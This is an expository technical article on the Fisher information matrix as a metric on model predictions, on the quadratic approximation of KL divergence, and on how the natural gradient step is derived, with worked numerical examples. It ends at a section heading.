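# Fisher information as the local geometry of parameter updates, and where its quadratic approximation fails in natural gradient optimisation

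## Models as probability distributions, and what a parameter update changes

The Fisher information matrix is a square table of numbers that measures how much a statistical model's predictions change when its parameters move slightly. Statisticians have used it since the 1920s to work out how precisely they can estimate an unknown quantity from data. Its best-known use in machine learning is natural gradient descent, a training method that uses the matrix to help set the direction and size of each change to a neural network's parameters. The method relies on a quadratic formula that describes how the predictions change close to the current parameters. Training a network takes thousands of steps, not all of them small, so it matters where the formula stops being accurate.

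### A network as a probability model

A probability model assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For an image classifier, the outcomes are labels; for a language model, they are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, so changing the parameters changes the probabilities. A large network has billions of parameters, and θ stands for the whole list.

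The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer produces logits, which are raw numbers of any size and either sign, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two outcomes a single logit is enough, and the sigmoid function does the conversion:

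$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In that case the logit equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

The smallest useful example has one parameter and no input. It assigns probability p = σ(θ) to outcome 1 and 1 − p to outcome 0. This one-logit model is a coin with an adjustable bias, where θ = 0 gives p = 0.50 and θ = −4.6 gives p = 0.01. We can work out everything about it by hand or with a pocket calculator, so it is useful for checking claims about much bigger models.

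Models that output probabilities are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. It is the average, over the training examples, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. An outcome given probability 0.50 has a loss of 0.693 nats, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.605 nats. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

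Networks that predict a quantity instead of a category can also be treated as probability distributions. Shun-ichi Amari's *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* treats such a network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The negative log-probability of the observed value is then half the squared error plus a constant, so minimising squared error maximises the probability.

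Gradient descent is the basic way to reduce the loss. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step moves the parameters the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, a positive number that the person training the network chooses. The gradient over a whole dataset takes too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from small batches of examples, as Grosse explains in *Chapter 2* of the notes for a University of Toronto course on neural network training. In the one-logit model, the derivative of the loss is p − 1 if the outcome was 1. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent therefore raises θ by 0.50 when p = 0.50 and by 0.99 when p = 0.01.

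### Measuring a change in predictions

How different are the predictions after a step? The usual answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions q and p it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The KL divergence of q from p is how much more log-probability q gives than p, on average, to outcomes drawn from q. Nielsen (2013), in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry*, writes it as a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that p gives to outcomes from q, and the entropy is the average that q gives to the same outcomes.

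Moving the one-logit model from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises p from 0.50 to 0.731. Half the outcomes of the old model are 1s, which have a negative log-probability of 0.313 nats under the new model, and half are 0s, which have 1.313 nats. The average, 0.813 nats, is the cross-entropy. Subtracting the old model's entropy of 0.693 nats gives the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, 0.120 nats. In data compression, this means that recording 1,000 fair coin flips with a code designed for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time takes about 173 more bits than with a code designed for a fair coin.

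Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence from 0.120 to 0.111. Because it is not symmetric and also breaks the triangle inequality, it is not a distance in the strict sense. In *Chapter 3* of the same notes, Grosse (2021) lists the properties that make it useful anyway. It is never negative, and it is zero between a distribution and itself. Its formula contains no parameters, so describing the same pair of distributions with different parameters gives the same divergence.

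A network gives a different distribution for each input, so comparing two settings of its parameters requires averaging the divergence over inputs from the data. The one-logit model has no input, so this step is unnecessary.

### Equal distances, unequal changes

The straight-line distance between the old and new parameters, which plain gradient descent implicitly uses to measure an update, is a poor guide to how much the predictions changed. Three updates to the one-logit model, each raising θ by exactly 1, show this.

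| p before | p after | Change in p | KL divergence, old to new (nats) | Fall in loss if the outcome is 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.0070 | 0.983 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.1201 | 0.380 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.0037 | 0.006 |

The move from 0.50 produces about seventeen times the divergence of the move from 0.01, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The same change in θ therefore changes the probability much more near 0.50 than near 0.01.

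In the top row, the probability of outcome 1 nearly tripled, yet the divergence is tiny. This is because the KL divergence averages over what the old model would produce, and the old model produced outcome 1 only once in a hundred times. The divergence can therefore stay small even when a rare and serious failure becomes much more likely. The last column also ranks the rows differently from the divergence column, since the loss falls most in the top row, where the divergence is small. A single step can change the predictions a lot and the loss only a little, or the reverse.

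With more parameters, a large change in the parameters can leave the distribution unchanged. For example, adding 5 to every logit of a softmax doesn't change any of the probabilities.

Straight-line distance also depends on arbitrary choices of unit. Grosse gives the example of a linear regression with one input in minutes. If the derivative of the loss with respect to that input's weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight by 0.02. If the same input is recorded in seconds, the equivalent weight is 60 times smaller and the derivative is 60 times larger, so the step is 1.2 in the new units, or 72 in the old ones. The change of unit multiplies the effective learning rate by 3,600, even though the problem is the same.

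A useful measure of length would vary across parameter space so that a given length always meant roughly the same change in the predictions. The Fisher matrix supplies such a measure, called a metric, which gives the length of a small displacement at each point of parameter space.

### Curvature

Metrics and most training methods depend on one piece of calculus, the second-order Taylor expansion. It replaces a complicated function near a point by a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature there. For a loss L and a small displacement d,

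$$L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the products are single numbers. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the loss's slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes.

In the one-logit model the Hessian is a single number, p(1 − p). Start at θ = 0, with outcome 1 as the observed outcome. The loss is 0.693, the slope is −0.5 and the second derivative is 0.25. For a displacement of d = 1, the expansion predicts a loss of 0.693 − 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.318, close to the true loss of 0.313. For d = 4, the two correction terms cancel and the expansion predicts no improvement, but the true loss falls to 0.018. Taylor's theorem guarantees only that the error shrinks faster than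 the square of the distance as the distance goes to zero. It does not specify how small a displacement must be for the expansion to be accurate.

With many parameters, the Hessian is too big to read entry by entry, so its eigenvalues are a useful summary. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Grosse and Ba note in *Lectures 7–8*, from another Toronto course, that because the Hessian is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors can be chosen as perpendicular axes. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λt² to the quadratic, so λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ is positive, the loss curves upwards; if it is negative, the loss curves downwards; and if it is zero, only higher-order terms, if any, bend the loss.

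Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), whose Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along a and 0.005 along b. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the remaining distance along an axis with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. A learning rate of 0.01 brings a to its minimum in one step, but b closes only 1% of its remaining gap per step and needs about 69 steps to halve it. A learning rate above 0.02 would speed up b, but a would overshoot by more each step and diverge. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress along directions with small eigenvalues. Avoiding this slowdown is a large part of the appeal of methods that rescale the gradient by a matrix before taking the step.

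Real networks are much more lopsided than this. Grosse describes the typical spectrum during training as some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and many zeros. The zeros occur because a network with more parameters than it needs can change in some directions without affecting the loss.

### Where the ideas came from

The usual reference for Fisher information is Fisher (1925), *Theory of statistical estimation*. Harold Hotelling was the first to treat the Fisher information matrix as a metric, according to Nielsen (2018), *An elementary introduction to information geometry*. Stigler (2008), *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, reports that a colleague read out a summary of Hotelling's paper at a meeting in December 1929 and that only an abstract was ever published, so few people can have noticed it at the time. C. R. Rao found the same metric independently in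 1945, in the paper that Nielsen credits with opening up the field of information geometry. In a 1972 Russian monograph, Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only one that certain statistically important transformations leave unchanged, as summarised in Dowty (2017), *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*. The publisher's catalogue dates the English translation, *Statistical decision rule and optimal inference*, to 1981, while Nielsen dates it to 1982. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Its standard citation is Amari (1998), *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, though Amari had already defined it in a 1996 conference paper on structured parameter spaces.

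### Three approximations

Using the Fisher matrix to choose a training step, or to predict its effect, can involve three approximations. They are easy to confuse because each involves a matrix and a small displacement, but they can fail separately.

The *quadratic model of the divergence* approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions as ½dᵀFd, where d is the parameter displacement and F is the Fisher matrix at the starting point. It estimates how much the predictions change, and it can be accurate whether or not they improve.

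The *quadratic model of the loss* is the Taylor expansion above, with the Hessian or a substitute as the curvature term. It approximates how well the model does on the data after a step. A step can stay well within the range where the divergence formula is accurate and still produce a loss that differs from the one the quadratic model predicts.

The *fixed-matrix assumption* is that a Fisher matrix or Hessian measured at one point stays valid throughout training. Amari noted in the 1996 paper that the metric's matrix generally depends on the parameters. In the one-logit model, the second derivative is 0.25 at p = 0.50 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so a value measured at one point is wrong by a factor of about 25 at the other. This is true even if every step between them was small enough to be described well by a quadratic recomputed at that step.

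## How the Fisher matrix measures the distance between nearby models

The formula ½dᵀFd comes from differentiating the KL divergence twice. Both derivatives involve the score, which is the gradient of an outcome's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Moving the parameters slightly in the direction of the score makes that outcome more likely.

### The score and its covariance

In the one-logit model, the score is 1 − p for outcome 1 and −p for outcome 0. At p = 0.01, those values are 0.99 and −0.01. Weighted by the model's own outcome probabilities, the average score is 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.

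The average is zero in other models too, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the score. Writing s(y) for the score of outcome y, we get

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, s(y) = 0, \qquad s(y) = \nabla \ln p_\theta(y)$$

Grosse gives a more intuitive reason. When the data come from the model itself, the current parameters already maximise the average log-probability, so its slope there is zero.

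The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the score with itself, over outcomes from the model:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[ s(y)\, s(y)^\top \right]$$

The entry in row i and column j of the Fisher matrix F is the average product of the score's components i and j. Because the mean score is zero, F is also the score's covariance matrix. In the one-logit model, F is a single number, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

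The second derivative of the loss in that model is also p(1 − p). To see why, differentiate the zero-mean equation once more. The product rule gives two terms:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \nabla^2 \ln p_\theta(y) + \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, s(y)\, s(y)^\top = 0$$

The second sum is F, so F is also the negative expected Hessian of the log-probability:

$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[ \nabla^2 \ln p_\theta(y) \right]$$

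With finitely many outcomes, this needs only positive probabilities that are twice differentiable in the parameters. With infinitely many, differentiating inside the sum or integral must also be valid.

The two expressions agree on average, but they needn't agree for any single outcome. At p = 0.01, the squared score is 0.98 for outcome 1 and 0.0001 for outcome 0, while minus the second derivative is 0.0099 for both. Weighting the squared scores by 0.01 and 0.99 also gives 0.0099. The weights have to be the model's own probabilities for the averages to agree. Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that averaging the loss's second derivatives over the model's outcomes gives F, while averaging them over the outcomes in the training data gives the Hessian H.

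The outer-product form also guarantees that F has no negative eigenvalues. For any displacement d, dᵀFd is the average of (sᵀd)², and an average of squares cannot be negative.

### Expanding the KL divergence

Now move the parameters from θ to θ + d. The log-probability of each outcome has the Taylor expansion

$$\ln p_{\theta+d}(y) = \ln p_\theta(y) + s(y)^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top \nabla^2 \ln p_\theta(y)\, d + O(\|d\|^3)$$

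The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is the average of ln p_θ(y) − ln p_{θ+d}(y) over outcomes from the old model. Subtracting removes the constant term, and taking the average gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) = -\,\mathbb{E}[s]^\top d \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla^2 \ln p_\theta\right] d + O(\|d\|^3) = \tfrac12\, d^\top F d + O(\|d\|^3)$$

The linear term vanishes because the mean score is zero. We can also see this from the divergence itself, which is zero at d = 0 and never negative, so d = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero.

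Swapping the two models leaves the second-order term of the KL divergence unchanged, so the divergence is symmetric for very small displacements. The average is now over outcomes from the new model, whose probabilities are p_θ(y)(1 + s(y)ᵀd) to first order. Multiplying these probabilities by the log-ratio s(y)ᵀd + ½dᵀ∇² ln p_θ(y)d and summing over outcomes gives two second-order terms. The average of (sᵀd)² is dᵀFd, and the second-derivative term averages to −½dᵀFd, so they sum to ½dᵀFd, as before.

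For the one-logit model, the formula's accuracy depends on the starting point and the step. The table compares the divergence from the old model to the new one with the prediction ½p(1 − p)d².

| p before | Predicted, step of 1 (nats) | Actual, step of 1 (nats) | Actual ÷ predicted, step of 1 | Actual ÷ predicted, step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.1201 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
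| 0.99 | 0.0050 | 0.0037 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

F is the same at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so the formula gives the same divergence at both. For a step of 1, the actual divergences differ by almost a factor of two because the formula leaves out third-order and higher terms.

### The matrix for a softmax

With three classes, the score with respect to the logits is a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, minus the list of probabilities. Its covariance is

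$$F_R = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

The subscript R marks this as the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, with the logits as its parameters. The diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. For the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the matrix is

$$F_R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.223 & -0.163 & -0.060 \\ -0.163 & 0.185 & -0.022 \\ -0.060 & -0.022 & 0.082 \end{pmatrix}$$

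For a list d of changes to the logits, dᵀF_R d is the variance of those changes, with each class weighted by its probability. Raising only the first logit by 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of 0.00111 nats; the true value is 0.00110. Raising the first logit by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.0037, well above the 0.0020 that the diagonal entries alone would predict. Raising all three by 0.1 correctly gives zero, since equal changes have no variance.

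Grosse recommends a quicker way to compute the same matrix, which is to differentiate ln Σe^z twice, where the sum runs over all the logits. This works because the log-probability of a class is its logit minus ln Σe^z. The logit is linear, so all the curvature comes from ln Σe^z, which doesn't depend on which class occurred. Differentiating ln Σe^z once gives the probabilities, so F_R is also the matrix of first derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits. The first column of the matrix above means that raising the first logit by 0.1 changes the three probabilities by about +0.022, −0.016 and −0.006.

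### From logits to network parameters

A network's parameters affect its predictions only through the logits. For a given input, let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of logit i with respect to parameter j. By the chain rule, the score with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ times the score with respect to the logits, which we can call r. J is the same whichever outcome occurs, so it comes outside the average over outcomes:

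$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[ J^\top r\, r^\top J \right] = J^\top\, \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[ r\, r^\top \right] J = J^\top F_R\, J$$

Averaging over inputs x gives the Fisher matrix of the network:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ J^\top F_R\, J \right]$$

Martens credits this formula to Park and colleagues in 2000. Geometers call F a pullback because it carries a measure of length from output space back to parameter space. The length of a parameter displacement d is the length of the change it produces in the logits, Jd, measured with F_R.

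Grosse and Martens justify the average over inputs differently. Grosse says the definition of Fisher information for a probability distribution does not apply directly to a network, so he uses the pullback to define the matrix. Martens combines the network with a fixed distribution of inputs to form a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The input distribution has no parameters and contributes nothing to the score, so both approaches give the same matrix.

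Take a classifier with one logit, z = wx + b, and suppose the data contain two inputs, x = 1 and x = 3. The Jacobian is (x, 1). At w = b = 0 both predictions are 0.50, so F_R is 0.25 for each input, and the average is

$$F = \frac{0.25}{2}\left[ \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right] = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

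Raising w by 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of 0.00625 nats. Also lowering b by 0.2 increases the length of the move in parameter space from 0.10 to 0.22, but reduces the predicted divergence to 0.00125 nats. The change in b cancels much of the effect of the change in w, so the two logits move by only −0.1 and +0.1.

F is exactly the second derivative of the divergence at d = 0, even though it contains only first derivatives of the network. The second derivatives of each logit drop out because they are multiplied by the derivative of the divergence with respect to that logit, which is zero at d = 0. The corresponding derivative of the loss is usually not zero, so the Hessian of the loss has an extra term containing the second derivatives of the logits.

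For networks that predict the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, F_R is the identity matrix and F is the average of JᵀJ. The KL divergence between two such distributions is exactly half the squared distance between their means, so any error in ½dᵀFd comes from the network's nonlinearity.

The full matrix for a network with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to store. Martens multiplies F by a vector without storing F, in three stages: a linearised forward pass multiplies by J, a small calculation at the output multiplies by F_R, and an ordinary backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ. Computing the predicted divergence for a known displacement doesn't require the backward pass. Grosse also describes a way to estimate F by sampling an input from the data and a label from the network's own predicted probabilities, then backpropagating the score of that label.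 The covariance of the resulting vectors is F. Using the label from the training data instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

F also depends on the choice of inputs. Martens notes that Amari's 1998 paper worked out F for a network without hidden layers on normally distributed inputs, while Park and colleagues averaged over the training inputs. In the example above, leaving out x = 3 cuts the predicted divergence for a change of 0.1 in w from 0.00625 to 0.00125 nats.

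### Changing the parameters without changing the model

The same chain rule shows what happens when we describe a model with different parameters. Suppose θ is a smooth, invertible function of new parameters φ, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ. Then

$$F_\varphi = K^\top F_\theta\, K, \qquad d\theta = K\, d\varphi$$

Here dθ and dφ are the same infinitesimal displacement in the two descriptions. Substituting one equation into the other gives

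$$d\varphi^\top F_\varphi\, d\varphi = d\varphi^\top K^\top F_\theta\, K\, d\varphi = d\theta^\top F_\theta\, d\theta$$

Changing the parameterisation changes the entries of the Fisher matrix and the components of the displacement, but not the length, √(dθᵀF_θ dθ). In Grosse's regression example, switching from minutes to seconds multiplies the weight's entry in F by 3,600. It also makes any change in the weight 60 times smaller. Because the formula squares that change, the two effects cancel and the length of the update stays the same.

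We can also use p as the parameter of the one-logit model. The derivative of θ with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the Fisher matrix becomes 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.50 this is 4, compared with 0.25 when θ is the parameter. Raising θ by 0.01 from that point raises p by 0.0025, and the squared length is 0.000025 with either parameter.

The agreement breaks down for larger steps. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.731 is a step of 1 in θ and 0.231 in p. For the same two models, the quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.125 nats using θ and 0.107 using p, while the true value is 0.120. The estimates differ because the formula applies the Fisher matrix from the starting point to the whole step, and equal steps in θ do not correspond to equal steps in p.

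To get a finite distance that doesn't depend on the parameters, add up the infinitesimal lengths along a path, using the local matrix at each point. The shortest such path between two distributions has a length called the Fisher–Rao distance. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, explain it geometrically. Taking the square root of every probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the Fisher–Rao distance is twice the length of the arc between two such points:

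$$d_{FR}(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The Fisher–Rao distance between Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities 0.50 and 0.731 is 0.480. Half its square is 0.115, which lies between the KL divergences in the two directions, 0.111 and 0.120.

### What Chentsov's theorem settles

Any metric on a space of distributions is invariant under a change of parameters, provided its matrix transforms by the rule above, so this invariance does not distinguish the Fisher matrix from other metrics. Chentsov's theorem adds a stronger requirement that concerns the outcomes.

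Suppose someone tosses a biased coin and, after each head, tosses a second coin whose bias is already known. Recording the second toss splits "heads" into two outcomes but adds no information about the first coin's bias. Merging the two outcomes recovers the original record. A sensible measure of how much the first coin's bias has changed should be the same with or without the second toss.

The theorem covers probability distributions over any finite number of outcomes, all with positive probability. It considers every transformation that splits outcomes in fixed, known proportions, as the second coin does, and that merging can undo. It also assumes a Riemannian metric, which means that an inner product, varying continuously from one distribution to the next, supplies the lengths. Up to one constant factor, the only family of such metrics that all these transformations leave unchanged is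 the Fisher metric. For small changes uₐ in the probabilities pₐ, it gives the squared length

$$\sum_a \frac{u_a^2}{p_a}$$

Splitting an outcome in half illustrates the invariance. Its term u²/p becomes two terms, each equal to (u/2)²/(p/2), which add up to u²/p. Ordinary squared distance between probabilities is not invariant, because the same split changes u² to 2(u/2)² = u²/2.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) outlines the proof that the Fisher metric is unique. When all outcomes are equally likely, relabelling them cannot change any length, which fixes the metric at the uniform distribution up to a constant. Splitting outcomes into equally likely parts extends the result to every distribution with rational probabilities. For example, splitting the first outcome of (2/3, 1/3) in half gives three equally likely outcomes.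 Continuity then extends the result to the remaining distributions.

The theorem covers only infinitesimal changes, so it doesn't determine which divergence to use for finite steps. Jukić and Titov point out that the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), have the same local geometry up to scale. For small displacements, the KL divergence is four times the Hellinger one. But when the one-logit model moves from p = 0.50 to p = 0.9999, the KL divergence is 3.91 nats, while four times the Hellinger divergence is only 1.14.

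The difference also affects training. Jukić and Titov trained language models to match the predictions they make when given a worked solution, comparing several divergences on the same data. On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the KL divergence lowered average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks outside the training set by 8.1 percentage points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrised relative of KL with the same local geometry up to scale, lowered it by 0.1 points. Both raised accuracy on held-out problems from the training set's own source by around 20 points. The two losses are almost interchangeable when the model being trained is close to its target, but here it was often far away.

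The theorem also does not determine which inputs to average over, because it concerns a single distribution over outcomes and a network has one for each input. Martens recovers the average by treating inputs and outcomes as one joint distribution, but this still requires choosing a distribution of inputs. Picozzi tested the effect of this choice in four language models by searching for a change to their internal activity that would shift a chosen behaviour while disturbing other text as little as possible. Averaging the metric over prompts from the text to be protected at least halved the disturbance to that text, compared with averaging over the prompts used to find the change.

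The Fisher metric may also not be the right choice for training. Grosse wrote in 2021 that one could argue for ordinary distance between logits in classification, and that nobody had compared the two directly. Chentsov's theorem shows that distance between logits cannot have the Fisher metric's invariance, but it does not show that a network would train worse with it.

### A test on language models

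Picozzi compared the quadratic formula with the measured KL divergence in 11 language models from six families, with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The test perturbed the activations, the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers, and left the weights alone. Picozzi added a small vector δh a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each network, for 99 settings in all. The predicted divergence was ½δhᵀGδh, where G is the pullback JᵀF_R J and J now contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. The prediction used only the unperturbed network and had no adjustable scale.

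The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi describes the perturbations as "the coarsest resolved local steps", a label that doesn't specify their numerical size. Taylor's theorem guarantees a ratio close to 1 for small enough steps, so the median mainly confirms that the derivatives and arithmetic were right. The range is more informative because it shows that at least one step described as local produced 22% more divergence than predicted.

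Another experiment in the same paper gives less direct evidence about larger steps. Picozzi shifted a chosen behaviour by a fixed amount, once along the ordinary gradient and once along a form of the natural gradient, and measured how much more KL divergence the ordinary gradient caused. The natural gradient's advantage was predicted from G. At relative intervention sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10, the measured advantage was on average 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 times the predicted one, and this ratio fell at each increase in all 11 models. The local prediction therefore gets worse as the intervention grows. But the advantage compares two divergences, and errors that affect both can cancel, so these figures don't give the size at which ½δhᵀGδh itself is wrong by 10% or 20%.

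In another experiment, Picozzi set features of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M to zero one at a time, and so did not choose the size of each change. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features. Over 303 removals, the predicted and measured divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.896 when the predictor was simply how strongly the feature was active. The formula therefore ranked the removals by effect very accurately, but a rank correlation does not measure scale, so it would be just as high if every prediction were half the true value.

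The derivation also applies to changes in weights, because it requires only that the logits be a smooth function of whatever is changed, whether that is a weight, an activation or part of the input. *GIF* (2026) proves the same expansion for small changes to the representation of a prompt, with a proof checked in the formal language Lean. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) also studies prompts, and notes that other researchers have used the Fisher metric on network parameters, for example to decide which ones to remove. Picozzi applies the formula to weights too, summing it over examples to guide fine-tuning, but that experiment compares the side effects of training methods and does not check the predicted divergence against the measured one.

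The numerical accuracy does not carry over so easily. The closest weight change to Picozzi's perturbation is a change to a layer's bias, which adds the same vector to the activations for every input. A training step changes weights in many layers at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose the logit is the product of a chain of ten weights, all equal to 1. Adding 0.1 to the activation halfway along raises the logit by exactly 0.1, as the first derivative predicts. If 0.1 is added to every weight instead, the first derivatives predict a rise of 1.0, but the logit rises by 1.59.

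## How the natural gradient step follows from the metric

The Fisher matrix F gives a length to every small change in the parameters, but only the gradient of the loss, ∇L, shows which changes improve the model. Two arguments justify combining them into the natural gradient step, −F⁻¹∇L. One treats F as a metric and the other treats it as an approximation to the Hessian, but only the second gives a step size.

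### Steepest descent under a metric

Write g for the gradient ∇L(θ). A small displacement d changes the loss by about gᵀd. This linear estimate has no minimum, because doubling any step that lowers the loss also doubles the predicted fall. We therefore have to limit the size of the step, and the answer depends on how we measure size. Pierrot, Perrin and Sigaud (2018), in *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework*, derive six training methods from this one problem by changing only the matrix that measures the step. The identity matrix measures straight-line length and gives ordinary gradient descent. With the Fisher matrix, the problem is

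$$\min_d\; g^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12\, d^\top F d = \varepsilon$$

where ε is the amount of KL divergence, in nats, that we are willing to spend on the step.

At the solution, no small move along the surface ½dᵀFd = ε can lower gᵀd any further. This means that the gradients of the two functions with respect to d, which are g and Fd, must be parallel. With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the condition is g + μFd = 0. If F is invertible, then d = −(1/μ)F⁻¹g, and substituting this into the constraint gives μ:

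$$d = -\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

The direction is −F⁻¹g whatever the value of ε. The length depends on ε, and nothing in the derivation tells us what ε should be. Pascanu and Bengio (2013), in *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks*, absorb the square root into the learning rate, which gives the usual form of the method:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, F^{-1} \nabla L(\theta)$$

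With a constant ε, every step changes the predictions by the same estimated amount, so training can never settle, as Pierrot and colleagues point out. If α is constant instead, the steps shrink as the gradient does.

The derivation uses a linear approximation of the loss and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. Martens shows that if we instead minimise the true loss subject to a bound on the true KL divergence, the direction of the best step approaches −F⁻¹g as the bound goes to zero. For a step of any finite size, the best direction generally differs from −F⁻¹g.

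### A worked example

The classifier from the previous section has one logit, z = wx + b, and two inputs, x = 1 and x = 3. Suppose their labels are 0 and 1. At w = b = 0 both predictions are 0.50, and the gradient of the loss is the average of (p − y)(x, 1), where y is the label:

$$g = \tfrac12\left[\,0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

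Gradient descent therefore raises w and leaves b alone. The Fisher matrix at this point has entries 1.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and inverting it gives

$$-F^{-1}g = -\begin{pmatrix}4 & -8\\ -8 & 20\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

The natural gradient step raises w and lowers b by twice as much, which puts it at an angle of 63° to the gradient descent step. Raising w alone raises both logits, including the one for x = 1, which should fall. Lowering b as well moves each logit towards its label.

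The table compares a short natural gradient step with two gradient descent steps, one with the same predicted divergence and the other with the same straight-line length.

| Step | Change in w | Change in b | Straight-line length | Predicted divergence (nats) | Predicted fall in loss, gᵀd only (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.224 | 0.00125 | 0.050 |
| Gradient descent, same divergence | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.00125 | 0.022 |
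| Gradient descent, same length | 0.224 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.03125 | 0.112 |

The natural gradient is the direction of steepest descent when step length is measured by the change in predictions, and for the same change it lowers the loss more than twice as fast as gradient descent. Gradient descent is steepest when length is measured by distance in parameter space. Over the same distance, it lowers the loss more than twice as fast as the natural gradient but changes the predictions 25 times as much.

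Subtracting 2 from both inputs makes them −1 and 1. The model can still represent the same functions, but F becomes 0.25 times the identity matrix, so the two methods agree on the direction. The unit natural gradient step still moves the logits by −2 and 2, so only gradient descent needed the centring to take a good direction.

Martens proves that this invariance is exact, for steps of any size, when the old parameters are a linear function of the new ones plus a constant. If the relationship is nonlinear, the invariance is only approximate. The one-logit model at p = 0.50, with outcome 1 observed, shows the difference. With θ as the parameter, a unit natural gradient step raises θ by 2, so p becomes 0.881. With p itself as the parameter, the unit step raises p by 0.50, to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, p becomes 0.5498 with θ as the parameter and 0.5500 with p as the parameter.

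None of this explains why the KL divergence is the right quantity to limit. As Amari noted, gradient learning also works if we multiply the gradient by the inverse of any other positive-definite matrix (one whose eigenvalues are all positive), and a small enough step of that kind always lowers the loss. Martens objects that the geometric account gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should reduce the loss more than an ordinary gradient step when both step sizes are well chosen. His own explanation depends on the curvature of the loss.

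### Splitting the Hessian

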